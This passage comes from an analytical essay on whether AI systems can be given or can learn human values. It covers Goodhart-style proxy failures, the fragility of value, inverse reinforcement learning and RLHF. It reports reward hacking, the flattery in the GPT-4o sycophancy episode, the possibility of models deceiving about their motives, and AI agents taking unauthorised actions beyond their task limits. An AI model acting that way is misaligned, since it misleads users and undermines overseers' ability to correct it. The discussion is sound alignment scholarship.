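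Another of Hibbard's safeguards was to count dead people as maximally unhappy, so that the machine could not increase measured happiness by killing miserable people. But the machine would then keep dying patients alive as long as it could, even those in severe pain who clearly asked to die.

By 2012 the two sides were closer than their emails suggest. In *Muehlhauser-Hibbard Dialogue on AGI* (2012), Hibbard agrees that any summary of human values a person could write would be inaccurate, but he still expects machines to learn those values. Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Singularity Institute, a research group concerned with the dangers of AI, answers that being able to learn our values doesn't give a machine a motive to act on them. This is a better answer to Hibbard than the smiley-face objection because it applies even if the machine understands us perfectly.

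In his 2026 account of the dispute, Heylighen notes the objection that replacing happiness with smileys is hardly a sign of intelligence, but he accepts that badly specified objectives are a real problem. Programs trained by reward do find ways to collect it that their designers never intended, which researchers call reward hacking. Teachers do much the same when they teach to the test because their school judges them by exam results.

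### Moral theories as instructions

In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) ask what would happen if a machine acted on moral theories that philosophers have defended. They imagine a genie who will return in fifty years and permanently enforce whatever moral principles you give it throughout the universe. They call it a Golem Genie, after a creature from Jewish folklore that in some stories does exactly what people tell it, such as polishing a dish until it is as thin as paper. They think an advanced machine could, like the genie, be extremely powerful and take its instructions literally.

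Muehlhauser and Helm expect a machine told to maximise pleasure to fill the universe with copies of the smallest possible mind, each repeating the most pleasant experience there is. Defining pleasure more exactly doesn't help much. A machine that maximised activity in the pleasure hotspots of human brains could rewire people so that lying motionless on the ground felt wonderful. If the definition covered any reward signal, the machine could build trillions of tiny minds, each raising its own signal to the highest number it could. A machine that aimed only to minimise human suffering would have a reason to kill everybody painlessly.

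A machine that maximises the satisfaction of people's desires can also go wrong, because it is often easier to change what people want than to give it to them. Suppose Anna and Ben both want to win the same chess match. At most one of them can, but if the machine rewires them so that all they want is to lie on the ground, it can satisfy them both. A desire theorist could reply that only the desires people had before the machine interfered should count. That rules out the rewiring, but the machine would then ignore the new desires of anyone who later changed their mind for a good reason, unless the theorist also specified which changes were legitimate.

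Rules such as "do not harm humans" have similar problems. Someone has to define harm, and sometimes every available action, including doing nothing, harms somebody.

These are predictions about imaginary machines, and Muehlhauser and Helm admit that they cannot show that every moral theory would have unwanted results. They leave many theories untested, including prioritarianism and Ross's. A committed hedonist could also welcome the outcome in their first prediction. If pleasure is the only good, a universe of tiny blissful minds may be as good as a universe can get, and our dislike of it is a mistake. Muehlhauser and Helm conclude only that pleasure isn't the only thing we *value*. This is a more modest claim than that pleasure isn't the only good, but it is the one that matters to anybody who wants a machine to promote what people value.

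### How fragile is value?

The thesis that value is fragile implies that a machine that maximised one of these definitions might achieve nothing we want, even though each definition captures something that matters. The Arbital article describes a hypothetical exact definition of worthwhile happiness that takes up 1,000 bytes. A machine with only 950 of them may produce none of the value instead of 95 per cent of it, for example because the missing bytes specified that someone must be conscious.

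In *Value is Fragile* (2009), Yudkowsky gives two more examples. A mind that shared all our values except our dislike of boredom might replay a single excellent experience for ever. A mind that cared about our feelings but not about what they refer to might endlessly feel that it had made a discovery or helped a friend, without doing either. He argues that losing any one of several things would destroy nearly all the value, even if we kept everything else, though he accepts that some omissions would do less damage.

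In a simple example, well-being depends on two goods, a and b, and a machine has ten units of resources to divide between them. If the definition of well-being includes only a, the machine puts all ten units into a. How much well-being is lost depends on how the two goods combine.

| Value of the result | Best possible | Maximising a alone | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| a × b | 25 | 0 | 0% |
| √a + √b | 4.47 | 3.16 | 71% |
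| a + b | 10 | 10 | 100% |

If the goods multiply, the omission removes all the value. If each has diminishing returns, as in the middle row, it removes 29 per cent. If they add up at the same rate, it removes none. So whether value is fragile depends on how goods combine, and we can't determine that by counting the missing bytes.

The same is true of Arbital's 1,000 bytes. Suppose they describe twenty goods, with 50 bytes for each, and the machine is missing the 50 bytes for one of them. If value is the product of all twenty goods, and the machine produces none of the missing one, the result is worth nothing. If each good separately contributes a twentieth of the total, the machine can still achieve 95 per cent of the possible value.

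Leaving out a good can also be much worse than giving it the wrong weight. Suppose the true value is a × b, but the machine maximises a³ × b², which gives a too much weight. With ten units to divide between them, it puts six into a and four into b, and the result is worth 24, when the most possible is 25.

Human values probably include both goods that multiply the value of other goods and goods that add to the total independently. Consciousness looks like a multiplier, because most of us think that friendship and discovery would be worth little if nobody experienced anything. Unseen beauty, if it has any value, seems to add a little regardless of what else exists. Yudkowsky chose examples that suit his argument, but his conclusion requires only a few multipliers. Whoever writes the specification then has to know which goods are multipliers, or include every good that might be one.

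### Values that grow with resources

Dai's suggestion that only a few of our values keep growing with resources may offer a solution. In *Complexity of Value ≠ Complexity of Outcome*, he imagines an alien with all the values of a typical human, plus an even stronger wish to fill the universe with "orgasmium", matter arranged to feel intense pleasure. As long as this is impossible, the alien behaves almost exactly like one of us. If the alien passed its values on to a superintelligent machine, those complex values would produce a very simple future.

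If we are like the alien, we might be able to write down the few values that grow with resources and leave out the rest. Dai wasn't sure we are like it. His shortcut also works only if none of the values we leave out are multipliers, and his argument gives us no way to find out whether any of them are.

### What a theorem adds

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model the problem mathematically. A person, whom they call the principal, gets utility from L different features of the world. Resources are limited, so the principal can't have unlimited amounts of everything. An agent, such as an AI system, acts on the principal's behalf, but its proxy objective includes only some of the features.

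They prove necessary and sufficient conditions under which an agent that keeps optimising *any* such incomplete proxy eventually drives the principal's utility arbitrarily low. This can be much worse than getting nothing. Suppose utility is ln a + ln b, where ln is the natural logarithm, and a and b again share ten units. An even split gives about 3.2. If the agent moves resources from b to a until only a thousandth of a unit of b is left, utility falls to about −4.6. With a millionth left, it is about −11.5, and it keeps falling without limit as b approaches zero.

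The theorem doesn't show that human values meet its conditions. With √a + √b, the loss could never be more than 29 per cent. But the result is still worrying, because the agent takes resources away from b just because it can use them for a, even if it doesn't dislike b or know about it.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also describe two changes that can lead to better results. One is to let the objective refer to the full state of the world, for example by penalising changes to anything it otherwise leaves out. The other is to let the principal update the proxy as the agent works. Suppose utility is again a × b, and the agent allocates its ten units one at a time. If the principal keeps telling it to produce whichever good is scarcer, it produces five units of each, for a utility of 25. If she notices the neglect of b only after eight units have gone to a, the highest utility she can still get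 is 8 × 2, or 16. If she notices only after all ten have gone to a, utility is zero.

Limiting how hard the agent optimises might help too. Under the same formula, an agent that started from an even split and moved only one unit from b to a would reduce the value from 25 to 24. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) cites the theorem alongside other works that discuss this remedy.

### Grace's doubts

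Katja Grace, who studies the future of AI, questions the fragility thesis in *But exactly how complex and fragile?* (2019). She notices that the usual examples leave out something important, such as consciousness or boredom, much as a description of a face might leave out the nostrils. A machine that had learned from many faces might get some details slightly wrong, but most of the faces it produced would still look very much like faces. She thinks learned values might similarly be close enough to ours. She also suspects that a hundred people who spent a hundred years writing a description would do far better than one writer who spends an hour inventing mistakes.

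The difference between wrong weights and missing goods supports Grace's argument, since the machine with the wrong weights kept 96 per cent of the value. But her comparison with faces is imperfect, because a program that produces typical faces stays close to the examples it learned from, while a maximiser looks for whatever scores highest, which may be nothing like them. One commenter replied to Grace that any maximiser would find "bugs" in its model of human morality and exploit them. So learned values may be good enough for a machine that acts much as people do, but still fail in one that searches for the best possible world.

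Grace also doubts that any machine will suddenly take over the world and keep the same values forever. If AI systems gain influence gradually, people can modify or replace them as problems appear. Corporations and many other powerful things already don't share most people's values, and laws and social pressure keep them more or less under control. The outcome then depends on whether people can correct AI systems faster than the systems gain influence. She regards this as an empirical question, and the prospects didn't look obviously hopeless to her. The answer could matter a great deal, as the example of the principal who notices the neglect of b early rather than late shows.

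### Training a chatbot on approval

Companies already train AI systems on proxies for what is good for their users. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and the new version flattered people. OpenAI wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* that the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

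OpenAI had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It thought this and other changes had together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting the flattery. Users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update anyway.

This failure was much milder than any in the thought experiments, because approval was only one part of the objective and the model couldn't stop the company from replacing it. The quick withdrawal fits Grace's picture of people correcting mistakes as they appear. But the usual checks missed the problem, because several of them also measured approval. The flattery was obvious enough for users to complain about, and a subtler fault might have lasted much longer.

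Later studies compared users' approval with other things that matter to them. Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, ran two experiments with 1,604 people. Those who discussed a personal conflict with a flattering model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the model's answers as better and were more willing to use it again. Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, examined 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude. Users gave higher ratings to conversations with more potential to distort their beliefs or lead them to act against their own values, though severe cases occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations.

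These results are good evidence that approval can rise while something else people care about gets worse. They are weaker evidence about well-being itself, which neither study measured directly. Some of the people who became less willing to make up after a quarrel may have been better off without the relationship.

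## Can a machine learn what people value without a definition?

A machine may be able to learn what people value without anyone writing a definition. In value learning, it infers their values from evidence such as the jobs they apply for, the friends they keep and the food they leave on their plates. A thumbs-up is also some evidence of what a person values, though it is a bad definition of what is good for her. A machine that learns this way might pick up details that no author of a definition would think to include.

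People often act against their values because they are tired, mistaken or weak-willed. To infer a person's values from her behaviour, a machine therefore needs an account of how her values lead to what she does. So value learning still needs the theory of minds it seemed to avoid.

### Working backwards from choices

In reinforcement learning, a programmer writes a reward function, a rule that gives a number to each action in each situation, and a machine learns to collect as much reward as it can. In inverse reinforcement learning, the machine observes a person's behaviour and looks for a reward function that would explain it. With that function, it may find better ways than her own to get what she wants, or help her in situations she has never faced.

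Since people make mistakes, researchers usually assume only that someone is more *likely* to choose an option the more she values it. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, describe the most common version, called Boltzmann rationality. If U(c) is how much a person values option c, the probability that she chooses it is proportional to an exponential:

P(c) ∝ exp(β U(c)).

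The number β measures how reliably she picks what she values. When β is zero, she picks at random, and as β increases, she comes closer to always picking the option she values most.

Suppose Anna has tea on 88 mornings out of 100 and coffee on the other 12. If we divide one probability by the other and take logarithms, we get

β (U(tea) − U(coffee)) = ln(88/12) ≈ 2.

We can learn only this product from her choices. If β is 1, she values tea 2 units more than coffee. If β is −1, meaning she tends to choose whatever she values less, she values tea 2 units less than coffee. Researchers exclude this second possibility by assuming that β is positive. That assumption is sensible for Anna, but her choices on those hundred mornings are not evidence for it.

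### One policy, three explanations

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that the problem is much more general. They split a person into a reward function R, which represents what she values, and a planner p, which stands for everything that turns her values into behaviour, including her skills, habits and biases. Together these produce her policy π, a complete rule for what she does in every situation:

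p(R) = π.

Even if the machine is given π exactly and can therefore predict everything she will ever do, it can't work out R.

For example, Ben walks to work on dry days and takes the bus when it rains. Let the reward function R give him 1 for doing what he already does in each kind of weather and 0 for anything else. At least three accounts of Ben fit his policy perfectly.

| Account of Ben | His reward function | How he chooses |
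|---|---|---|
| Rational | R | He takes the action with the highest reward |
| Perfectly perverse | −R | He takes the action with the lowest reward |
| Without values | 0 for everything | He has a fixed habit for each kind of weather, whatever the reward |

The perverse account fits because minimising −R is the same as maximising R. All three accounts predict the same behaviour but call for different kinds of help. If the machine modelled Ben as rational, it would support his routine. If it modelled him as perverse, it would put him on the bus in sunshine and make him walk in the rain. If it modelled him as having no values, it would conclude that nothing it did could help or harm him.

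Armstrong and Mindermann prove that any reward function fits a person's behaviour if we choose the planner to match. The problem for the machine is therefore that far too many patterns fit, whereas McDowell's shapeless concepts might suggest that there is no pattern to learn. This ambiguity is also worse than the ambiguity about scale, which only affects comparisons between people, because Ben's behaviour also fits a reward function that reverses all his rewards and so turns his best outcome into his worst.

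A machine that knew nothing about people's planners couldn't guarantee a small loss by acting cautiously, either. Armstrong and Mindermann adapt an earlier theorem to show that, whatever the machine did, its loss under some reward function would be at least half the worst possible loss. That reward function might be the person's own, since none has been ruled out.

### Why the simplest explanation is no better

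When so many explanations fit, Occam's razor favors the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann tested whether this works for values, measuring simplicity by description length.

Anyone who has a planner and a reward function can get the policy by applying one to the other, which takes only a short program. So for every pair that fits,

K(π) ≤ K(p, R) + c.

But anyone who has the policy can also write down the account without values in a few extra lines. Call its planner h, for habit. It ignores rewards and always returns π, so

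K(h, 0) ≤ K(π) + c′.

So the account in which Ben values nothing is at most c + c′ longer than any account that fits, including the simplest. The same reasoning applies to the rational and perverse accounts in the table, because R was also built from Ben's policy.

Suppose someone found the correct description of Ben's values (a reward function) and of how he pursues them, mistakes included (a planner). Putting a minus sign in front of each would give a second description that fits his behaviour equally well but reverses everything he values. The two descriptions would be almost the same length, so a machine can't use simplicity to work out whether to give people what they want or the opposite.

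This result depends on the programming language used, as does any claim about description length. The proofs assume a language in which simple operations, such as adding a minus sign, have short programs.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the correct account is probably longer than the wrong ones, because it has to separate what people want from what they do by mistake. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they were willing to pay for things, and the effect seems to have been stronger for chocolate than for wine. A perfect record of behaviour would include every price people offered but not which part of each price was a mistake, so a description of their values would have to add that.

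Judgements of what is rational also vary between cultures, and a person's account of her own values can change with the order of the questions. So we can't solve the problem just by asking Ben to point out his own mistakes.

### What people assume about one another

Yet people work out one another's values every day. If Ben leaves his queen undefended in a game of chess against his daughter and groans when she takes it, everyone in the room concludes that he wanted to win and made a mistake. The groan is also behaviour, and would fit a planner that makes Ben groan when he gets what he wants, but nobody in the room considers that explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people share assumptions about what others are likely to value and what counts as roughly rational, and that these assumptions did not come from observation alone. They call them normative assumptions and think a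 machine needs some too.

If the machine could examine Ben's brain instead, that would help, because a brain that stores a separate habit for every situation should look different from one that makes plans. But the machine would still need to know which brain activity represents what Ben values. This might matter a great deal, because Berridge distinguishes wanting from liking, and an addict can have a powerful urge for something she no longer enjoys. Even with a complete map of her brain, a machine couldn't work out whether to serve her wanting or her liking unless someone had supplied a theory of well-being.

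Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest assuming that people are resource-rational, meaning that they make good use of limited time and thinking power. Many apparent biases then make sense. For example, someone who follows a habit when she is in a hurry saves the effort of planning. A machine that made this assumption would give more weight to decisions people had thought about for longer. It would also reject the perverse account of Ben, in which he always does the opposite of what he values, because that wouldn't be a good use of his time and thinking power.

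Resource rationality is probably a better starting point than simplicity. Armstrong and Mindermann considered the related idea that our biases were the best use of limited thought in our ancestors' environment. They thought it would be extremely hard to apply, and pointed out that it wrongly assumes our goals roughly amount to reproductive success. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues don't need that assumption. But they do say resource rationality is appealing partly because it makes sense of people as rational creatures, so it is the kind of normative assumption Armstrong and Mindermann asked for. It is also a theory of human minds, so anyone who uses it has to say how much thinking people can do and how much time and effort it takes.

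### Clicks and crisps

Many existing algorithms skip this step. Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2023), in *The Inversion Problem*, imagine a smart pantry that observes what its owner eats and orders more of it. She can't resist Doritos, so she used to keep only a few small bags in the house. The pantry gradually replaces them with large bags, which she finishes. It is very good at predicting what she will eat, but she now eats many more Doritos than she wants to.

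Kleinberg and Mullainathan use the term "inversion problem" for cases like this, where the goal concerns a mental state but the data cover only behaviour. They compare such cases to sonar. A submarine's crew can measure how long an echo takes to return, but they need to know how fast sound travels in the water to turn that time into a distance. Timing more echoes won't give them the speed. Similarly, more data about clicks can help predict what someone will click next without showing whether she is glad she clicked.

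They describe an audit of Facebook that found this kind of gap. In the United States, the algorithm that orders users' feeds ranked posts by friends of another race lower, even after the auditors accounted for how interested each user was in the content. The auditors found the same pattern between Hindus and Muslims in India. Yet when they asked users directly, users seemed to value both groups' posts equally. The algorithm that suggests new friends, a choice people make more carefully, showed no such pattern. In a laboratory version, time pressure seemed to increase the bias.

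These results fit the view that people scroll on autopilot and that the algorithm learned their automatic reactions. But people may also tell a researcher what they think sounds fair. To decide how far to trust a survey, we need a theory of when people are sincere, just as we need a theory of attention to interpret clicks.

The woman with the pantry made the rule about small bags, but she also finishes the large ones, so why does the rule count as what she really wants? A desire theorist who gives priority to desires about life as a whole can answer that the rule reflects such a desire. A hedonist would want to know how much she enjoys the Doritos and how much she minds the consequences, and might sometimes conclude that she is better off eating the large bags. What a machine ought to infer from her behaviour therefore depends partly on which theory of well-being is true.

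### What a rating measures

Companies usually train chatbots on ratings instead of clicks, in a process called reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, a program learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and the company then trains the chatbot to give answers that the program scores highly.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that these ratings measure qualities such as how well a response follows the instructions, not whether it is good without qualification or good for the user. This is like judging whether something is a good knife. An essay written for a student can follow her instructions perfectly and still leave her knowing less than if she had written it herself.

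People's preferences about their own welfare can also differ from their overall judgements. In one of Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' examples, most users say they would enjoy a chatbot that wrote out copyrighted stories for them. Counting these answers might reasonably measure how much users would enjoy the chatbot, but it doesn't settle whether companies should offer it, because the users' answers didn't consider the authors whose stories it would copy. Similarly, if most raters don't notice a kind of insult that demeans a minority, averaging their ratings of a text's harmfulness will hide the harm.

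A reward function can fail to capture even one person's values. Someone may have to choose between staying in a democracy where she risks severe poverty and moving to a secure country without political freedom. She may think neither option is better. If they were equal, a small bonus, such as a slightly larger flat in the secure country, should settle the choice, but it often doesn't. A single score can't represent this, because two scores are either equal or one is higher. A method that adds up the reward at each moment also has trouble representing values that stretch over time, such as keeping a promise. It would give Nozick's life of improving happiness the same total as that life in reverse, so it couldn't represent a preference for the first.

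Preferences also change, and people can adapt theirs to oppression or addiction. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore need to say which changes are legitimate, and they accept that it isn't obvious how. Desire theorists face the same problem if a machine can rewire what people want.

They would allow a single reward function for narrow tasks, such as buying groceries, where people are usually willing to trade one thing off against another. For a general assistant, they instead recommend the ideal of a *good assistant*, one that would not presume to know what the user values, would admit that some choices are hard, and would refuse to help her harm others. People would have to agree on the details of this ideal.

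This is an advantage because an assistant, like an accountant, can do its job without a complete theory of the good. But Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also want it to put a user's values ahead of her immediate requests when the two conflict, and to let those values grow without manipulating her. To do this, the assistant would need to distinguish values from passing wishes and growth from manipulation, which philosophers of well-being have long tried to do.

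### What researchers mean by "values"

Value alignment means training AI systems to act on human values. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) read 94 papers on it to find out what "values" meant in them.

| Finding | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Neither define nor describe values | 79% |
| Use preferences as a stand-in for values | 82% |
| Treat values as measurable | 90% |
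| Use some form of utility maximisation | 87% |
| Don't refer to a specific group whose values the system should follow | 91% |

Smart and colleagues argue that anyone who trains a system by optimising preferences is committed to monism about value, among other things. This is their interpretation of the method. They could not reliably classify papers as monist or pluralist, and when two of them judged the same paper, they agreed only 54 per cent of the time.

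The interpretation is also doubtful, because a pluralist who believes in ten goods with fixed weights can add them up and give a machine a single number to maximise. A single number does assume that every pair of options can be ranked, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues complain, and a pluralist may or may not accept this.

The sample probably exaggerates how much the field relies on preferences. Smart and colleagues started with four highly cited papers on learning from human feedback or building helpful assistants, one of which has "human preferences" in its title. They collected 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cited these four, sorted them by citation count, and kept 94 in which value alignment was a central topic. Papers that cite such work are likely to use preferences. Smart and colleagues say the figure for utility maximisation isn't surprising, because the usual training methods build it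 in. The study doesn't cover research published after 2024.

Most of the papers don't say what values are, which is harder to excuse but isn't always a fault. Smart and colleagues quote a 2023 paper by Collin Burns and others, which assumes that people can build an AI that does research and reliably avoids catastrophe without first solving the philosophical questions. That may be true, just as a doctor can avoid killing her patients without a theory of well-being. This defense is less convincing when a company claims that its system promotes human values in general.

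### Do language models already know what we value?

People write a great deal about what they value and why, and language models let value learning use this evidence, which inverse reinforcement learning lacked. When asked what to do if a neighbour is in labour and your car has a flat tyre, GPT-4, a model OpenAI released in 2023, gives a sensible answer without special training on such cases.

Yudkowsky and others at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the later name of the Singularity Institute, had stressed how hard it would be to specify what we value. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), Matthew Barnett argued that some people there should change their minds, because a program could now judge whether an outcome was good about as well as an ordinary person. That ability had come from training on text, not from decades of work on ethics.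 Barnett claimed that specifying values for a machine had turned out to be easier than MIRI expected. He emphasised that he was not accusing MIRI of predicting that AI systems would fail to understand human values.

A model like this gives an upper bound on the description length of what it has learned about values. If a model has a hundred billion adjustable numbers of 16 bits each, whatever it has learned about values fits in 200 gigabytes, most of which must concern other things. That is far too long for anyone to write, but a request for the model's verdict takes one line. Models also learn to judge ordinary cases easily, which is some evidence that our judgements follow patterns and aren't a mass of unrelated details.

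One reply from critics is that the neighbour in labour is an easy case, because people already agree about her and have written down thousands of similar cases. The definitions that worried Yudkowsky go wrong in strange cases that a maximiser tends to find, such as a universe of tiny learning programs. Nobody has a reliable answer in those cases for the model to learn.

People also mean different things by "human values". A model trained on text can learn what people say they value when asked. It may not learn what they would value after full reflection, and Carlsmith's doubts suggest there may be no single answer to that question. Barnett's evidence is strong if the goal is only machines that act decently by present standards, but much weaker if the goal is a specification that people would never regret.

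The best-known reply is that knowing what people value is different from caring about it. A con man needs an excellent understanding of what his victims value. Muehlhauser gave Hibbard the same answer in 2012, long before any machine could discuss ethics fluently. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, Barnett allows that GPT-4 might be lying about its motives, or might predict human morality without caring about it. But he finds it more plausible that good behaviour in training carries over to new situations, as it often does in people. He doesn't claim that this would make it easy to align machines smarter than us.

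Barnett also relies on the idea that evaluating something is usually easier than producing it. We can enjoy a novel we couldn't have written, so we might be able to supervise machines more capable than we are. Such supervision works best when faults are easy to see. It is less reliable for advice that users like but that slowly harms them, and approval ratings didn't reveal the flattery in GPT-4o before its release.

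### Knowing and acting

Whether models act on what they know is partly an empirical question. *SimpleToM* (2024) tests something similar, though with other people's beliefs, not values. Suppose Tom takes a sealed carton of sour milk to the till. A model has to say whether Tom knows the milk is sour, and whether he will pay for it or complain. Each question has two possible answers, so guessing gives 50 per cent. Several smaller models were right about what people knew about 88 per cent of the time. But even for large models, including GPT-4o and GPT-5, accuracy fell by at least 30 per cent when they had to predict what the person would do.

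A model can correctly answer a question about someone's mind and then fail to use that answer in the next question. This is a failure of reasoning and isn't evidence about the model's motives. But it means we can't infer how a model will behave from how well it answers direct questions, including questions about right and wrong.

Evidence about behaviour also supports Barnett's side. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) reports that the rate at which models refuse harmful requests has risen from almost zero for early language models to more than 97 per cent. That is hard to explain if training affects only what models know. But this rate still allows up to 30,000 failures per million harmful requests, and refusing a request is a much simpler test of good values than deciding what to do over a long task without supervision. Smart and colleagues (2026) include unauthorised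 actions by AI agents among the harms that people attribute to misalignment. An agent that takes such an action may have misunderstood the limits of its task, or represented them correctly and exceeded them anyway. Only a better understanding of the limits would fix the first problem, but it would not fix the second.

Smart and colleagues discuss two works from 2025 that suggest different answers. Mantas Mazeika and others reported that the preferences of recent language models form coherent systems, and that this coherence increases as models become more capable. If so, it makes sense to ask what a model values, though its values may differ from ours. Raphaël Millière argued that current training reinforces shallow habits of behaviour without giving models a real capacity to weigh one norm against another. If he is right, a model might behave well in familiar cases because it has good habits,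 but fail when two of those habits conflict.

This is the uncertainty that Armstrong and Mindermann described, with the machine in Ben's place. A model that behaves well could have good values, but it could also have only habits, or other aims that good behaviour currently serves. Researchers can test a model in far more situations than they could test a person, and can inspect its internal workings. But they still need assumptions about how its values, if it has any, would lead to its behaviour, and they have less reason to think that assumptions that work for people will work for a machine.

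### Principles in place of a definition

Developers write down in ordinary language how they want a model to behave, without waiting for these questions to be settled. Researchers at Anthropic proposed in 2021 that an assistant should be helpful, honest and harmless, and Smart and colleagues found that many later papers simply adopted these three words. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, a model criticises its own answers against a list of written principles, and its developers use the results to train it. OpenAI publishes a specification of how its models should behave. Laukkonen and colleagues also mention character training, which aims to give a model traits such as curiosity and honesty.

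Such a document can be short because the model has already learned, to some extent, what the words in it mean. A language model can often respond sensibly even to the sentence "Value is total well-being". But the part of the model that recognises well-being is still complex. The model acquired it in training, and nobody has written it out or checked it. If two models have learned slightly different meanings of "harmless", the same principle will produce different behaviour, and the difference may appear only in a case the developers never tested.

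Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think developers are right to rely on principles, and were already doing so when they asked raters to judge helpfulness and harmlessness. On their view, the ratings were evidence from which a machine could learn a standard, and were never the target themselves. This describes the practice more accurately than "satisfying human preferences" does, but it means that whoever chooses the standard is making a moral choice and can't present it as a measurement of what users want.

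### Flourishing without a theory of it

Most of these principles concern what a model should avoid. Laukkonen and colleagues, whose group includes researchers at Oxford, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, also propose "positive alignment", the development of systems that stay safe while actively supporting human and ecological flourishing. A model could pass every safety test and still flatter its users, distract them or leave them no better off. The group compares AI safety to twentieth-century psychology, which concentrated on mental illness until some psychologists began to study what makes lives go well.

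Laukkonen and colleagues draw on research in which flourishing covers physical and mental health, life satisfaction, meaning and purpose, character and virtue, and close relationships. This looks like an objective list, but they don't want AI systems to impose a particular idea of the good life. They expect the ingredients to vary between cultures and between people, and they warn against treating well-being as a single quantity to maximise. They think individuals and communities should decide what a system helps them pursue.

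The obvious objection is that steering people towards flourishing is paternalistic. The model has to act on some view of what flourishing is, and a user may not share that view or even notice it. Laukkonen and colleagues take this danger seriously, and distinguish guidance a user consents to from goals someone else sets for her. A user might choose a system that simply follows instructions, or one that holds her to her long-term aims.

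Consent answers much of the objection, but it doesn't make the system neutral between theories of well-being. If people's own choices determine what counts as flourishing, the system is close to applying a desire theory, and it would help someone who sincerely chose to spend her life counting blades of grass. If it gently encouraged her to see her friends instead, it would be relying on a list of things that are good for people whether or not they choose them. Consent also doesn't cover people who never choose. Laukkonen and colleagues report that more than a billion people use AI systems directly each month. If one in a hundred of them changed the settings, more than 990 million would get the developer's default idea of a good life.

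Even when a user does choose, it can be unclear what a system should do. Suppose the owner of the smart pantry tells it on Monday to buy only small bags of Doritos, then orders a large one on Friday night. If the pantry refuses, it holds her to a goal she set herself, though she may consider that paternalistic until the next morning. If it obeys, it goes back to giving her whatever she will eat. She consented to both instructions, so somebody has to decide whether Monday's takes priority over Friday's, and for how long.
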